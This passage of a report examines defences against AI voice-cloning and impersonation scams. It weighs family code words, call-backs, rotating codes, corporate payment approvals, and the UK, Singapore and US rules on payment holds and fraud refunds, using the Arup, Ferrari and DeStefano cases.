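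There is little evidence on how long any of these effects last. Kim and colleagues tracked suspicion only to the end of one simulated call, and a survey taken after the event cannot show how quickly knowledge fades, so it is hard to say whether a family should repeat its preparations every month or every few years. Kircanski and colleagues suggest teaching people to put off financial decisions until they are calm, though they did not test this. The advice is sound for advertisements, but a supposed kidnapper sets a deadline to make waiting seem impossible.

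### What to ask of a defence

The first thing to consider about a defence against these calls is who has to act. A phone that automatically ends a call from a spoofed bank number works no matter how frightened its owner is. If a person must act, it helps if that person is not the one taking orders from the criminal. Del Mastro's husband could in principle have rung Sarah from another phone while his wife was still talking, but he would have needed to know to do so.

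How much people have to remember also matters. They may need to remember both that a defence exists and what it is, but the memory experiments prompt them and test only the second. One simple action that the family has practised is more likely to work than a list of warning signs. A written reminder would also help, but only if it is within reach during the call, and Del Mastro left home soon after she answered.

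A good defence takes effect before the listener believes the story. In the kidnapping call, the crying voice came near the start, which left very little time. Once a parent believes the story, a check has to look safe to her as well as be reliable. It is very hard for her to hang up on a man who says he will kill her daughter if she does, but sending a silent message from a second phone might seem possible.

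Some people will forget the check, refuse to make it or let the caller talk them out of it. A notice in an app does not protect a person who never opens the app. A limit on how much money can leave an account would still reduce the loss. Del Mastro and her husband had no such limit, and by the last payment the criminals were asking for whatever the couple had left.

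## Family code words and other shared secrets

A shared secret, such as a family code word, lets Emma prove her identity to her grandmother when she calls from a nurse's phone, where any check that depends on her own phone would fail. The method is free, needs no software and works on a landline. It also works against a human mimic, because copying a voice does not reveal what its owner knows. But the family has to agree on the word before anyone needs it, and the grandmother has to ask for it while she believes that Emma is hurt.

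### Who recommends code words, and on what evidence

In its December 2024 alert, the FBI put a secret word or phrase first on its list of tips. It also advised people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice to tell a loved one from a clone, but the listening experiments suggest many people cannot do this. The FBI cited no evidence for either tip.

This advice predates the alert. In Japan, Saitama Prefectural Police (2023) told families to agree on a code word as a precaution against telephone fraud. Starling Bank, a British digital bank, has built its *Safe Phrases* campaign on the idea, and Age UK's *AI scams* gives older people the same advice. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) lists similar recommendations from police in Taiwan and an investor-education body in Hong Kong. These recommendations are based on a sensible argument rather than test results.

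The closest thing to a test of family code words is *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, a study presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop in 2025. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other experienced a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers concluded that the cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Participants thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could see was a code word that scammers would find hard to infer.

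Fourteen people who had just seen a clone succeed said a code word might have stopped it. They may be right, but the study did not test this by giving half the pairs a code word and counting how many used it. Their view that no other defense was available is also slightly out of date. Android introduced fake call detection a year later, and because the calls displayed a trusted number, it might now warn some of the people called.

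*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks and people who are blind or have low vision, describes a participant who knew of fake emergency calls to older people in her social circle. Her family then agreed on code words without guidance from any institution. A spoken code word suits people who cannot easily use a check that depends on a face or a screen.

### Agreeing on a word and using it

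A family needs to agree on a protocol for using its code word, including who asks for it, who says it and what happens if it is wrong.

The people who will use the code word should choose it together. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, recommends something that is easy to remember in a panic and not public, such as a family joke. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, rules out pets and favourite sports teams because criminals can find them on social media. A caller should also be unlikely to say the word by chance. An editor at Scientific American had trouble agreeing on a word with her partner, who kept thinking of situations in which a hostage-taker might use it innocently.

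Sharing the word in person is safest. Age UK says never to text it or post it online, but StaySafeOnline's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*, from the US National Cybersecurity Alliance, allows sharing it over an encrypted channel and storing it in a password manager. When another Scientific American editor suggested a secret question to her family, one of them immediately put the answer in a group text, so they had to start again. EFF suggests that people with weaker memories write the word down, since a scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. However, a note kept at home won't help someone who gets the call while they are out.

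Published advice differs on when to ask for the word. WeLiveSecurity suggests asking if you think the voice may be a deepfake. This is unreliable, because listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. EFF's advice to ask whenever somebody makes an urgent request for money is better, because such a request is much easier to notice than a flaw in a voice. If the family applies the rule to every such request, the grandmother also doesn't have to accuse Emma of being an impostor.

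Only the caller should say the word. According to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes*, the head of the Identity Theft Resource Center has said that some victims have spoken it first. A frightened grandmother might ask, "Emma, is it marmalade?", and the scammer need only answer "yes". A hint can be as damaging as the word itself, and *Question EVERYTHING*, from Surrey's police and crime commissioner, warns people never to prompt a caller with personal information.

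If the answer is wrong, nobody should send money until the family has confirmed the caller's identity another way. WeLiveSecurity suggests ringing the relative's usual number, writing to an existing family group or asking a question that only the family can answer. Agreeing on this rule in advance helps, because some people would pay despite their doubts. In a survey for Starling of more than 3,000 British adults, reported by CNN (2024), 8% said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for, even if the call seemed strange.

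The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* cautions that criminals may get hold of safe words. StaySafeOnline recommends using different words with different groups and replacing a word if anyone hints at it online, even by accident. A family should also replace its word after using it on a call that a stranger may have overheard. After each change, some relatives will probably keep giving the old word for a while.

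### What a right or missing word proves

Let r be the chance that a genuine relative gives the right word when asked, and g the chance that an impostor does. The right word multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by

r / g

and a missing or wrong word multiplies them by

(1 − r) / (1 − g)

Suppose that relatives recall the code word 70% of the time and impostors guess it 0.1% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) The right word then multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 700, while failing to give it only multiplies them by about 0.3. The table shows the resulting probability for different levels of belief before asking.

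| Chance before asking | After the right word | After a missing word |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 23% |
| 90% | 99.98% | 73% |

A caller who gives the right code word is almost certainly genuine, but one who can't may still be a real relative who has forgotten it. In the earlier ransom example, paying made sense for the mother if the chance of a real kidnapping was above 0.54%. If she initially puts that chance at 10% and the caller can't give the word, it falls to 3.2%, which is still about six times the threshold. She needs a second check before she can comfortably refuse.

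Practice mainly makes a missing word stronger evidence that the caller is an impostor. If rehearsal raised recall from 70% to 95%, the right word would multiply the odds that the caller is genuine by 950 instead of 700, which hardly matters. But a missing word would multiply those odds by 0.05, and the mother's 10% would fall to about 0.55%, almost exactly at the threshold.

Leaks weaken the evidence a code word provides. If one impostor in twenty has learned the word, the right answer multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by only 14, so a listener who was 10% sure beforehand should be just 61% sure afterward. Allowing more guesses also weakens the evidence, though less. An impostor who may try ten words, each with a 0.1% chance, succeeds about 1% of the time, which lowers the multiplier from 700 to about 70. Allowing one attempt, without hints, is enough and keeps the multiplier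 at 700.

Even a secret that has never leaked proves only that the caller knows it. A relative who is being forced to ask for money will give the right word, and so will a dishonest one.

### Fixed words, personal questions and changing codes

A family without a code word can still test a caller with a personal question. The question can be new each time, so a criminal cannot prepare for it, but the listener has to think of a good one during a frightening call.

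*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a personal question worked. Its focus groups included 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. One woman had received a call from a man who addressed her as his grandmother. When she asked his name, he asked whether she didn't know it. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

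Her question would probably not have stopped a criminal using a cloned voice, because he would have had to choose which grandson to copy and would most likely know his name. She also told the caller how many grandsons she had. Surrey's commissioner recommends asking for exact details of a shared memory, which are harder to find on a social media profile. EFF suggests asking for the name of the listener's own cat or the last time the two people met, but both answers may well be on Instagram.

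Real relatives can fail personal questions too. When the Scientific American editor's family tried to replace their leaked answer, they listed old memories and jokes and found that some relatives did not know the answers.

A changing code avoids both guessable facts and reusable words. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* describes a blogger's proposal from November 2026 that uses authenticator apps, which normally generate codes for logging in to websites. Every family member scans the same QR code, which puts one secret key on all their phones. Each phone then computes a six-digit code from the key K and the time t in seconds:

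code = f(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)

The brackets mean the phone divides the time by 30 and rounds down, so the code changes every half minute and is the same on every phone. The grandmother asks Emma for the first three digits, and Emma then asks her for the last three. They check in both directions because an impostor who asks for a code can pretend that any answer is correct. Splitting the code lets them do this without waiting for a new one. Three digits have 1,000 possible values, so a guess succeeds 0.1% of the time, the same rate as in the invented example. An editor at Scientific American had already set up much the same system with his brother.

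| | Fixed word | Personal question | Changing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Hard if the word is unusual | Easy if few answers are possible | 1 in 1,000 for three digits |
| Exposure on social media | Low, unless the word is a pet or a team | Often high | None |
| After a stranger hears the answer | Family must replace the word | Family cannot safely reuse the question | Code expires within 30 seconds |
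| What the relative must recall | The word | The answer | How to find the code |
| What the relative must have | Nothing | Nothing | A phone with the app |

The drawback in the last row is serious in an emergency. If Emma's phone broke in the accident, she can't get the code from the nurse's phone. A thief who has Emma's unlocked phone can read out the code, so, as the blogger points out, a correct code doesn't verify the person giving it. Everyone also has the same key, so a brother can pass as his sister unless the family sets up a separate code for each person.

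The code does not prevent relaying either. A criminal could call the grandmother in Emma's voice and Emma in the grandmother's voice, and relay the digits each reads out to the other. He could do the same with a fixed word, and could then reuse it in later calls.

Another risk is that families would get used to reading digits to callers. Criminals who pose as banks ask for login codes, and a grandmother who keeps her family code and her account codes in one app could read out the wrong one. A fixed word seems better for most families, with a personal question as a backup. The changing code may suit people who already use such apps and always have their phones with them.

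### Calls that make the question hard to ask

A supposed kidnapper can keep the relative's voice out of the conversation. WeLiveSecurity describes criminals who play the clone for only a few seconds at a time, mixed with sobbing and background noise. Del Mastro's caller did nearly all the talking himself. Even a real hostage would get no chance to say the code word in such a call, so the parent can infer almost nothing from its absence.

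Del Mastro could demand that the man put the question to her daughter. A real kidnapper who wants a ransom has some reason to agree, since an answer would show that the hostage is alive. A refusal is therefore mildly suspicious, but to make the demand, the parent has to defy a man threatening to kill her child. Arshad follows Del Mastro's story with advice from Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies voices, to agree on a code word. This is good advice for many cloned-voice calls, but a code word is harder to use in a call like Del Mastro's than in most others.

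In other calls, the person says she is badly hurt. An impostor can use a head injury to explain why "Emma" has forgotten the word, and the real Emma might forget it for the same reason. If the real Emma's chance of recalling the word falls to 40%, a missing word only reduces the odds that the caller is Emma to 0.6 of what they were. EFF notes that people forget basic things in a panic or after a trauma, which is also a reason not to rely on a personal question. If a supposed nurse or lawyer speaks for Emma, they would not know the word even if the story were true, so the grandmother can only ask where Emma is and check independently.

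Listeners often don't ask for the code word. Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher, told Scientific American that he likes code words, provided people have the clarity of mind to remember to ask for them. Jennifer DeStefano received a call in what sounded like the voice of her 15-year-old daughter, who was in fact safe on a ski trip. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, she said that people had probably never stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity.

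Many of the older people in the focus groups had already agreed on code words with their families, and they considered shared knowledge a strong protection. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that people must first recognise a call as suspicious, and better clones may make that harder.

Forgetting to ask can matter far more than a lucky guess. Suppose that 40% of listeners ask for the word, that 99.9% of impostors fail to give it, and that 60% of listeners then refuse to pay. The word protects about 24% of them:

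0.40 × 0.999 × 0.60 ≈ 0.24

These figures are also invented, but they show where effort would help. Making the word impossible to guess would leave the result at 24%, while getting 80% of listeners to ask would double it.

Dementia causes different problems depending on whether the caller or the person called has it. If Emma's grandfather has dementia and rings for help, he may give the right word only 10% of the time. A missing word then reduces the odds that the caller is really him only to 0.9 of what they were, so the family should disregard the missing word and check on him. If he is the person called, he may forget to ask for the word, or tell it to anyone who asks. A card beside his phone could remind him to pass any request for money to his daughter, but the card should not include the word, because he might read it out. He would probably be better off if somebody else had to approve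 large payments.

### Recall and adoption

No known trial has measured how often people remember a family code word, or remember to ask for one, under stress. Laboratory studies of stress and memory mostly used lists of words or pictures, so they cannot supply the 70% in the example. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* shows how a trial might begin. Researchers could give half the pairs a code word, wait a few months, then call them in a cloned voice and count how many ask for it.

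The advice on practising code words is reasonable guesswork. Farid and his wife occasionally ask each other for their word because they would otherwise rarely use it. StaySafeOnline suggests making a regular game of it, and also offers an exercise in which people talk to an AI voice that it warns may cry or yell. The exercise is closer to a real call than reciting the word is, but it would upset some people.

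The best figures on adoption come from Saitama, a prefecture next to Tokyo. In July 2024 its government sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 5,000 adults, and 2,502 replied, according to Saitama Prefecture's *令和 6 年度埼玉県政世論調査の結果がまとまりました* (2024). Saitama Prefecture's *特殊詐欺（サポート詐欺などを含む）被害防止に対する意識調査*, which gives the results on fraud, reports that only 2.1% of respondents, and 3.3% of those aged 70 or over, had agreed with their family on a code word for telephone calls.

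Ignorance of the fraud does not explain this, because just 1.2% said they did not know about calls from criminals who pose as a relative, and 86% had learned about them from television. The local police had also recommended code words the summer before. Among other precautions, 34.5% always left their answering machine on and did not pick up, and 24.4% looked at the caller's number before answering. Unlike a code word, these precautions do not require a conversation with the family.

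Neighbouring Chiba Prefecture's survey, *第５９回 千葉県政に関する世論調査*, found a higher figure, but for a broader question. Of 1,315 people who knew of such frauds, 10.6% had made, or were thinking of making, family arrangements for suspicious calls, which could be code words or just an agreed way of getting in touch.

No comparable survey has been found for Britain or the United States. The Saitama survey predates the FBI's alert, so adoption may have risen since. The "many" people with code words in LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups all lived in one facility, where neighbours may have told each other about the idea. LaRubbio and colleagues propose that schools teach children about code words so that a grandchild can start the conversation.

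Some people see no need for a code word. Of the 698 respondents in Saitama who took no precautions, 20.1% said one reason was that they would recognize the caller's voice. Among those aged 70 or over, the figure was 32.3%.

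## Calling back and delaying the payment

A call-back needs no agreement in advance, so a grandmother can use one even if her family has never discussed fraud. She hangs up, finds a number she already has for Emma, and calls it. If Emma doesn't answer, she tries someone likely to know where Emma is. Benda adds that people should never use a number the caller gives them. For a bank, the number on the card or statement is safe.

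Calling back works because spoofing only changes what a telephone displays when a call arrives. When the grandmother dials Emma's number, the network connects her to the phone that has that number, not to a criminal who displayed it a minute earlier.

A call-back can also settle whether the caller is Emma when she seems to be calling from a nurse's phone, which the automatic phone checks can't do. Even if Emma's own phone is broken, her grandmother can look up the hospital's main number and ask for her, though the hospital may be slow to confirm anything to a stranger.

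### When nobody answers

If Emma answers and is safe, the fraud is over. If she doesn't answer, the criminal's story looks more likely than before. Suppose that a relative in real trouble never answers, and that a safe relative misses a share u of calls. An unanswered call then multiplies the odds that the emergency is real by

1 / u

Suppose a child who is safe has a 40% chance of missing a parent's call (an invented figure), and a child in real trouble never answers. A parent who gave the caller's story a 10% chance of being true should raise that to about 22% if the call goes unanswered. Trying only one number can therefore leave her more willing to pay.

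Trying more people helps a lot. If three people could each confirm that Emma is safe, and each misses 40% of calls, the parent would fail to reach any of them only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). This assumes that they miss calls independently, which wouldn't be true of a family on the same flight. Karimi's *‘Mom, these bad men have me’* quotes FBI spokesperson Siobhan Johnson, who advises people not to post about upcoming trips because a mother cannot check on someone in the air.

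### Held lines, diverted calls and stolen numbers

On some landlines, a call stays connected after the recipient hangs up if the caller stays on the line. A criminal can therefore play a recorded dialling tone, and when the customer dials the bank's real number, an accomplice answers, pretending to be the bank. Which?'s *Phone scams* advises people to ring back from a different phone or wait at least 10 to 15 minutes. In a supposed emergency, using a different phone is much better, because few parents will wait that long.

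Other attacks target the number that the victim calls. A criminal may trick Emma into forwarding her calls to him, or persuade her phone company to move her number to his SIM card. Her grandmother's call then reaches him, and he can answer in Emma's voice. He has to deceive Emma or her phone company first, so this is more likely to happen to a company or a rich family than to a household picked at random. The same attack can work against a bank that calls a customer to confirm a payment. Calling a second relative as well gives some protection, because the criminal would have to take over that number too.

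### Reaching a bank on 159

In Britain, customers can call their bank back by dialling 159, a number launched in 2021 by the industry body Stop Scams UK. The caller chooses a bank by voice or keypad, and the service connects them to that bank's customer service department (MoneySavingExpert, 2025). Neighbourhood Alert's *Stop Scams* lists at least 20 participating bank brands, including the digital banks Monzo, Revolut and Starling. Three digits are easier to remember under pressure than a bank's full number, and the customer doesn't have to search online, where they might find a false number.

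Stop Scams UK's *Call 159* describes the aim of the number as breaking contact with the criminal before the customer shares information or pays. People had made more than a million calls to 159 by April 2025, but that total doesn't show how many callers had been talking to a criminal or would otherwise have lost money.

The 159 service never calls customers, according to Brill Parish Council's *Stop*, so an incoming call that displays 159 is fake. Calling 159 can still fail if the criminal holds the line open after the customer hangs up. Martin Lewis, the founder of MoneySavingExpert, warned when the service began that "Stop, hang up and call 159 is not enough" for this reason (MoneySavingExpert, 2021). A customer with the bank's app can avoid the problem by checking in the app whether the bank is calling.

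### Ringing from somebody else's phone

Hanging up to call back is little use to someone who believes that hanging up will get a relative killed. Jennifer DeStefano faced that threat against her daughter in January 2023, and other people made the call for her.

DeStefano answered her phone outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, where her younger daughter had a rehearsal. She heard what sounded like her older daughter, Brianna, sobbing. A man then said he would drug and assault Brianna if DeStefano called anybody, and demanded $1 million. DeStefano ran into the studio and screamed for help. According to Karimi, one mother there called 911. Another used the younger daughter's phone to try to reach Brianna and her father, who were at a ski resort 110 miles away.

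DeStefano kept the man talking and muted her phone whenever she spoke to the others. He lowered his demand to $50,000. He said a wire would be traceable, so he would collect her and the cash in a van, and she would have a bag over her head. Then someone handed her another phone, and Brianna told her that she was in bed and safe. (Courthouse News, reporting DeStefano's later testimony, says her husband gave her the news.) The ordeal had lasted about four minutes, and she had paid nothing. Police had not established whether the criminals used AI.

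The 911 dispatcher had recognised the fraud at once, and the mother who called 911 tried to convince DeStefano that it was a scam. DeStefano didn't believe her, because the crying sounded exactly like Brianna, and only contact with her family changed her mind. A bystander should therefore focus on ringing the relative rather than arguing that the call is a scam.

Del Mastro had less chance to do what DeStefano did. Her caller demanded to know what was happening whenever she went silent, so muting the phone would have been risky. She mouthed a few words to her husband, but they repeated the criminal's story without asking him to do anything. Johnson suggests writing a note to someone else in the house. Writing "Ring Sarah now" would have taken a few seconds and could have prompted him to call from his own phone.

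### Company payments: Arup and Ferrari

The fraud at Arup began in mid-January 2024 with a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* reports that in the fake video meeting, the false executive mostly gave instructions and then ended the meeting abruptly. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The fraud came to light when he contacted headquarters a week later. If he had made the same enquiry before the first transfer, it could have saved the whole $25.6 million.

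A similar attempt on a Ferrari executive failed that July. He received messages from an unfamiliar number, purportedly from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice, but did not rely on that impression. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases this account on unnamed people familiar with the incident.

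The Arup employee had been suspicious too, until the familiar faces and voices reassured him. The Ferrari executive demanded proof that did not depend on a face or voice. His question worked partly by luck, since he and Vigna had recently talked about a book. He was also senior enough to challenge a chief executive, which a junior clerk may not dare to do. But seniority is no guarantee. Ma reports in *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* that a senior director at another multinational sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the company's chief executive.

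A company can take the decision away from individual employees by making a call-back and a second approval compulsory for every payment to a new account:

1. The employee who receives the request enters the payment but has no power to release it.
2. The employee rings the person who supposedly made the request, using the number in the company directory.
3. A second employee, with a separate login, checks the request against a contract or invoice and confirms it independently.
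4. The payment system releases the money only after both have approved.

The second approval is valuable only if it is independent. Suppose a good fake fools each employee 20% of the time. If the two decide separately, it fools both 4% of the time. If they attend the same fake meeting, or the second simply trusts the first, it may fool both close to 20% of the time. This concern is realistic, since The Standard reports that the fake financial officer had also deceived some of the Arup employee's colleagues. Arup declined to give details when it confirmed the fraud, so it is unclear whether its transfers needed a second approval.

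Criminals can also keep each transfer below the amount that triggers a check. Arup's transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so a rule for payments above HK$20 million might have caught none of them. A company should apply the limit to the combined payments to each new recipient. It also has to include secret deals, since both scripts demanded secrecy. Executives have to accept being called back about their own instructions.

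Quick reporting can still help recover money when these checks fail. In Singapore, an employee sent more than US$499,000 on 26 March 2025 after a Zoom meeting with a fake chief executive. When the criminals asked for another $1.4 million the next day, he realised it was a scam and alerted the bank. Most of the money had already gone on to Hong Kong, but police there and in Singapore recovered over S$670,000, about the full amount, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong police force recover over $670000 in a scam* (2025).

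### Holding a payment in Britain

Families have no second approver, but a bank can partly fill that role. It can hold a payment, limit how much leaves an account in a day, ask the customer questions, or call a trusted contact the customer has named in advance. These measures can work even after the victim believes the story.

Since 30 October 2024, British law has let banks and other payment firms delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. Guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority requires an objective factual basis for the suspicion. The firm must use the time to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and can delay the payment only for as long as this takes. It must also give the customer its reasons, unless that would be unlawful, and pay any charges or interest that the delay causes, according to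 TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation*.

The law permits delays but does not require them, as a separate FCA consultation document makes clear. Different banks may therefore treat the same suspicious payment differently.

A payment hold helps most if somebody uses the time to check the story. When a criminal poses as a relative in distress, the bank employee could ask the victim for the relative's usual number and call it. The victim wouldn't have to hang up on the criminal, or even suspect the call.

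### What refunds have changed

Britain also requires payment firms to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer. Regulators call this kind of fraud authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorises the payment. The rule took effect on 7 October 2024 and replaced a voluntary code. The sending and receiving firms share the liability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), so the bank that holds the criminal's account now has a reason to look for him.

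The rule covers transfers within Britain up to £85,000. Firms may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to customers they judge vulnerable. In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, 88% of eligible losses, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

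About 31% of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule, some because they were civil disputes. The banks' own figures cover a wider range of frauds, including payments abroad, and show a lower refund rate. Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* puts refunds in 2025 at £354.3 million, or 61% of all APP losses.

Making banks refund victims might also lead the banks to stop more fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) compared losses in April to December 2023 with those in October 2024 to June 2025. Comparable losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Per £1 million sent, they fell by 36%, from £181 to £116.

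Frontier attributes much of the fall to the refund rule. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most to gain from better controls. But firms with unusually high rates would probably have moved towards the average anyway, which weakens this evidence. Interviews also give some support, with one firm calling the rule the main driver of its investment and another saying it had only sped up existing plans. The power to delay payments began the same month, and Frontier did not evaluate it, so delays may explain some of the fall.

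Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers outside its scope have risen by £39 million a year since 2023. The number of scams also began to rise again in spring 2025, mostly because of low-value purchase frauds. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says that reimbursement is not stopping the fraud. Fraud does remain common, but Frontier's figures suggest that the rule has reduced it. Losses to impersonation fraud, the category closest to cloned-voice calls, fell 12% in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, though this category includes impostors who use no synthetic speech.

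Frontier estimates that prevention, claims handling and other work cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Some banks had predicted that customers would become reckless once they expected a refund. The regulator sees no sign of this, citing the low rate of claims rejected for carelessness. But that rate depends partly on how strict firms are. One firm rejected over 25% of its cases on this ground, and others rejected none. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator promises to consult by the end of 2026 on applying the rules more consistently.

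### Singapore and the United States

Singapore goes further than a delay of a few days. Under its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, police can order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it. They are meant to use it as a last resort, when the person refuses to believe there is a fraud. They can still allow withdrawals for living costs. The power suits romance and investment scams that develop over weeks, but in a fake kidnapping the family may send the money before police can issue an order.

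American banks rely more on their own judgment. Benda says they train staff to notice sudden payments to new recipients, extreme urgency, demands for secrecy and customers who are being coached by phone. He asks Congress to protect banks from federal and state liability when they delay or restrain suspicious funds in good faith, which suggests some banks hesitate to do so now. American brokerage firms have to ask customers to name a trusted contact, whom the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. The contact gets no power over the account, but may know immediately that the scammer's story, such as a grandson being in jail, is false.

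Federal protection for unauthorised transfers generally does not cover payments that customers were tricked into making, so American victims depend more on speed and the bank's goodwill. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher among victims who report to their bank than among those who report elsewhere. Reporting alone may not explain the difference, since people who paid by card or bank transfer have more reason to call their bank, and a better chance of a refund, than people who handed over cash.

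### Real emergencies and coached customers

Every hold also risks delaying an honest payment. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, A its amount, s the share of frauds that a hold would stop, and D the cost of the delay to an honest customer. A hold does more good than harm when

p × s × A > (1 − p) × D

Suppose a bank can hold a £5,000 payment, and such holds stop half of frauds. If the delay would do an honest customer £50 of harm, the hold is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds about 2%. If the money is for a hospital deposit and the delay would do £2,000 of harm, the chance has to exceed 44%. These figures are invented, and the British legal test is not a probability. Fraudsters who make distress calls claim this second kind of urgency, which makes their frauds the hardest for a bank to stop with a hold alone.

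If the bank can verify the emergency quickly, D falls and this sum changes. The bank can ring the relative or the hospital, or offer to pay the hospital directly into an account it has checked. It can then release a genuine payment in an hour instead of four days. Frontier found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, especially for cryptocurrency and transfers abroad, but found little evidence of wider harm to customers or businesses. Its evidence came largely from interviews, which may miss the few people for whom a delay was serious.

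Questions from staff are less of a burden than a hold, but criminals coach customers to lie. A mother who believes her daughter will be killed if she tells the truth will say the money is for a new kitchen. Asking "Has anyone told you not to tell us the real reason?" may work better than asking what the payment is for, because it shows her the bank has seen this before. If she is holding a phone, staff can write the question down, since the criminal may be listening.

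A call to a trusted contact can expose a scam even if the customer lies to the bank, but only if the customer has named a contact and that person answers. If the contact is the relative whose voice the criminal copied, they can immediately tell the bank whether they asked for the money. But some people steal from their own parents, so a bank should let customers name more than one contact and shouldn't let a contact approve a payment for the customer.

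### Cash, gift cards and cryptocurrency

Criminals prefer payments that leave little time for any of this. The table shows who could still step in.

| Payment | Who could still stop it | British refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer within Britain | Sending or receiving bank | Covers up to £85,000 |
| Bank transfer abroad | Sending bank | Does not apply |
| Cash-transfer service | Shop assistant or transfer company | Does not apply |
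| Cash for a courier | Bank teller, at the withdrawal | Does not apply |
| Gift card | Shop assistant, or card company before the criminal spends the balance | Does not apply |
| Cryptocurrency | Bank that sends money to the exchange, then the exchange | Does not cover the cryptocurrency transfer |

Del Mastro and her husband used cash-transfer services, which made the money available in Mexico within ten minutes or ready for collection there. Britain's refund rule would not have covered these transfers. She tried to send $500 from a Safeway but couldn't, so she sent it from a Walgreens instead. She does not say why the first attempt failed, but refusing a payment at one shop does little if the next shop accepts it. To prevent that, transfer companies would have to share warnings across all the shops that sell their services.

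Daily limits are harder to get around, provided they apply to everything a customer can withdraw or spend. Del Mastro sent $2,500 and her husband $2,900. With a limit of $1,000 each, they could have lost at most $2,000 that day. But her money came from two accounts, and a separate limit on each would have let her send twice as much. A limit also fails if a frightened customer can raise it in the app while the criminal waits, so increases should take effect only after a day or more, though reductions can be immediate.

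A bank's last chance to stop a cash payment is often the withdrawal. DeStefano's caller wanted $50,000 in cash, a sum that few people can withdraw without speaking to an employee. With cryptocurrency, the bank sees only a transfer to an exchange, often into an account in the customer's own name, so the payment can look like an ordinary investment. The bank has to question the customer at that point, because no bank can get the coins back once the customer has sent them to a criminal's wallet.
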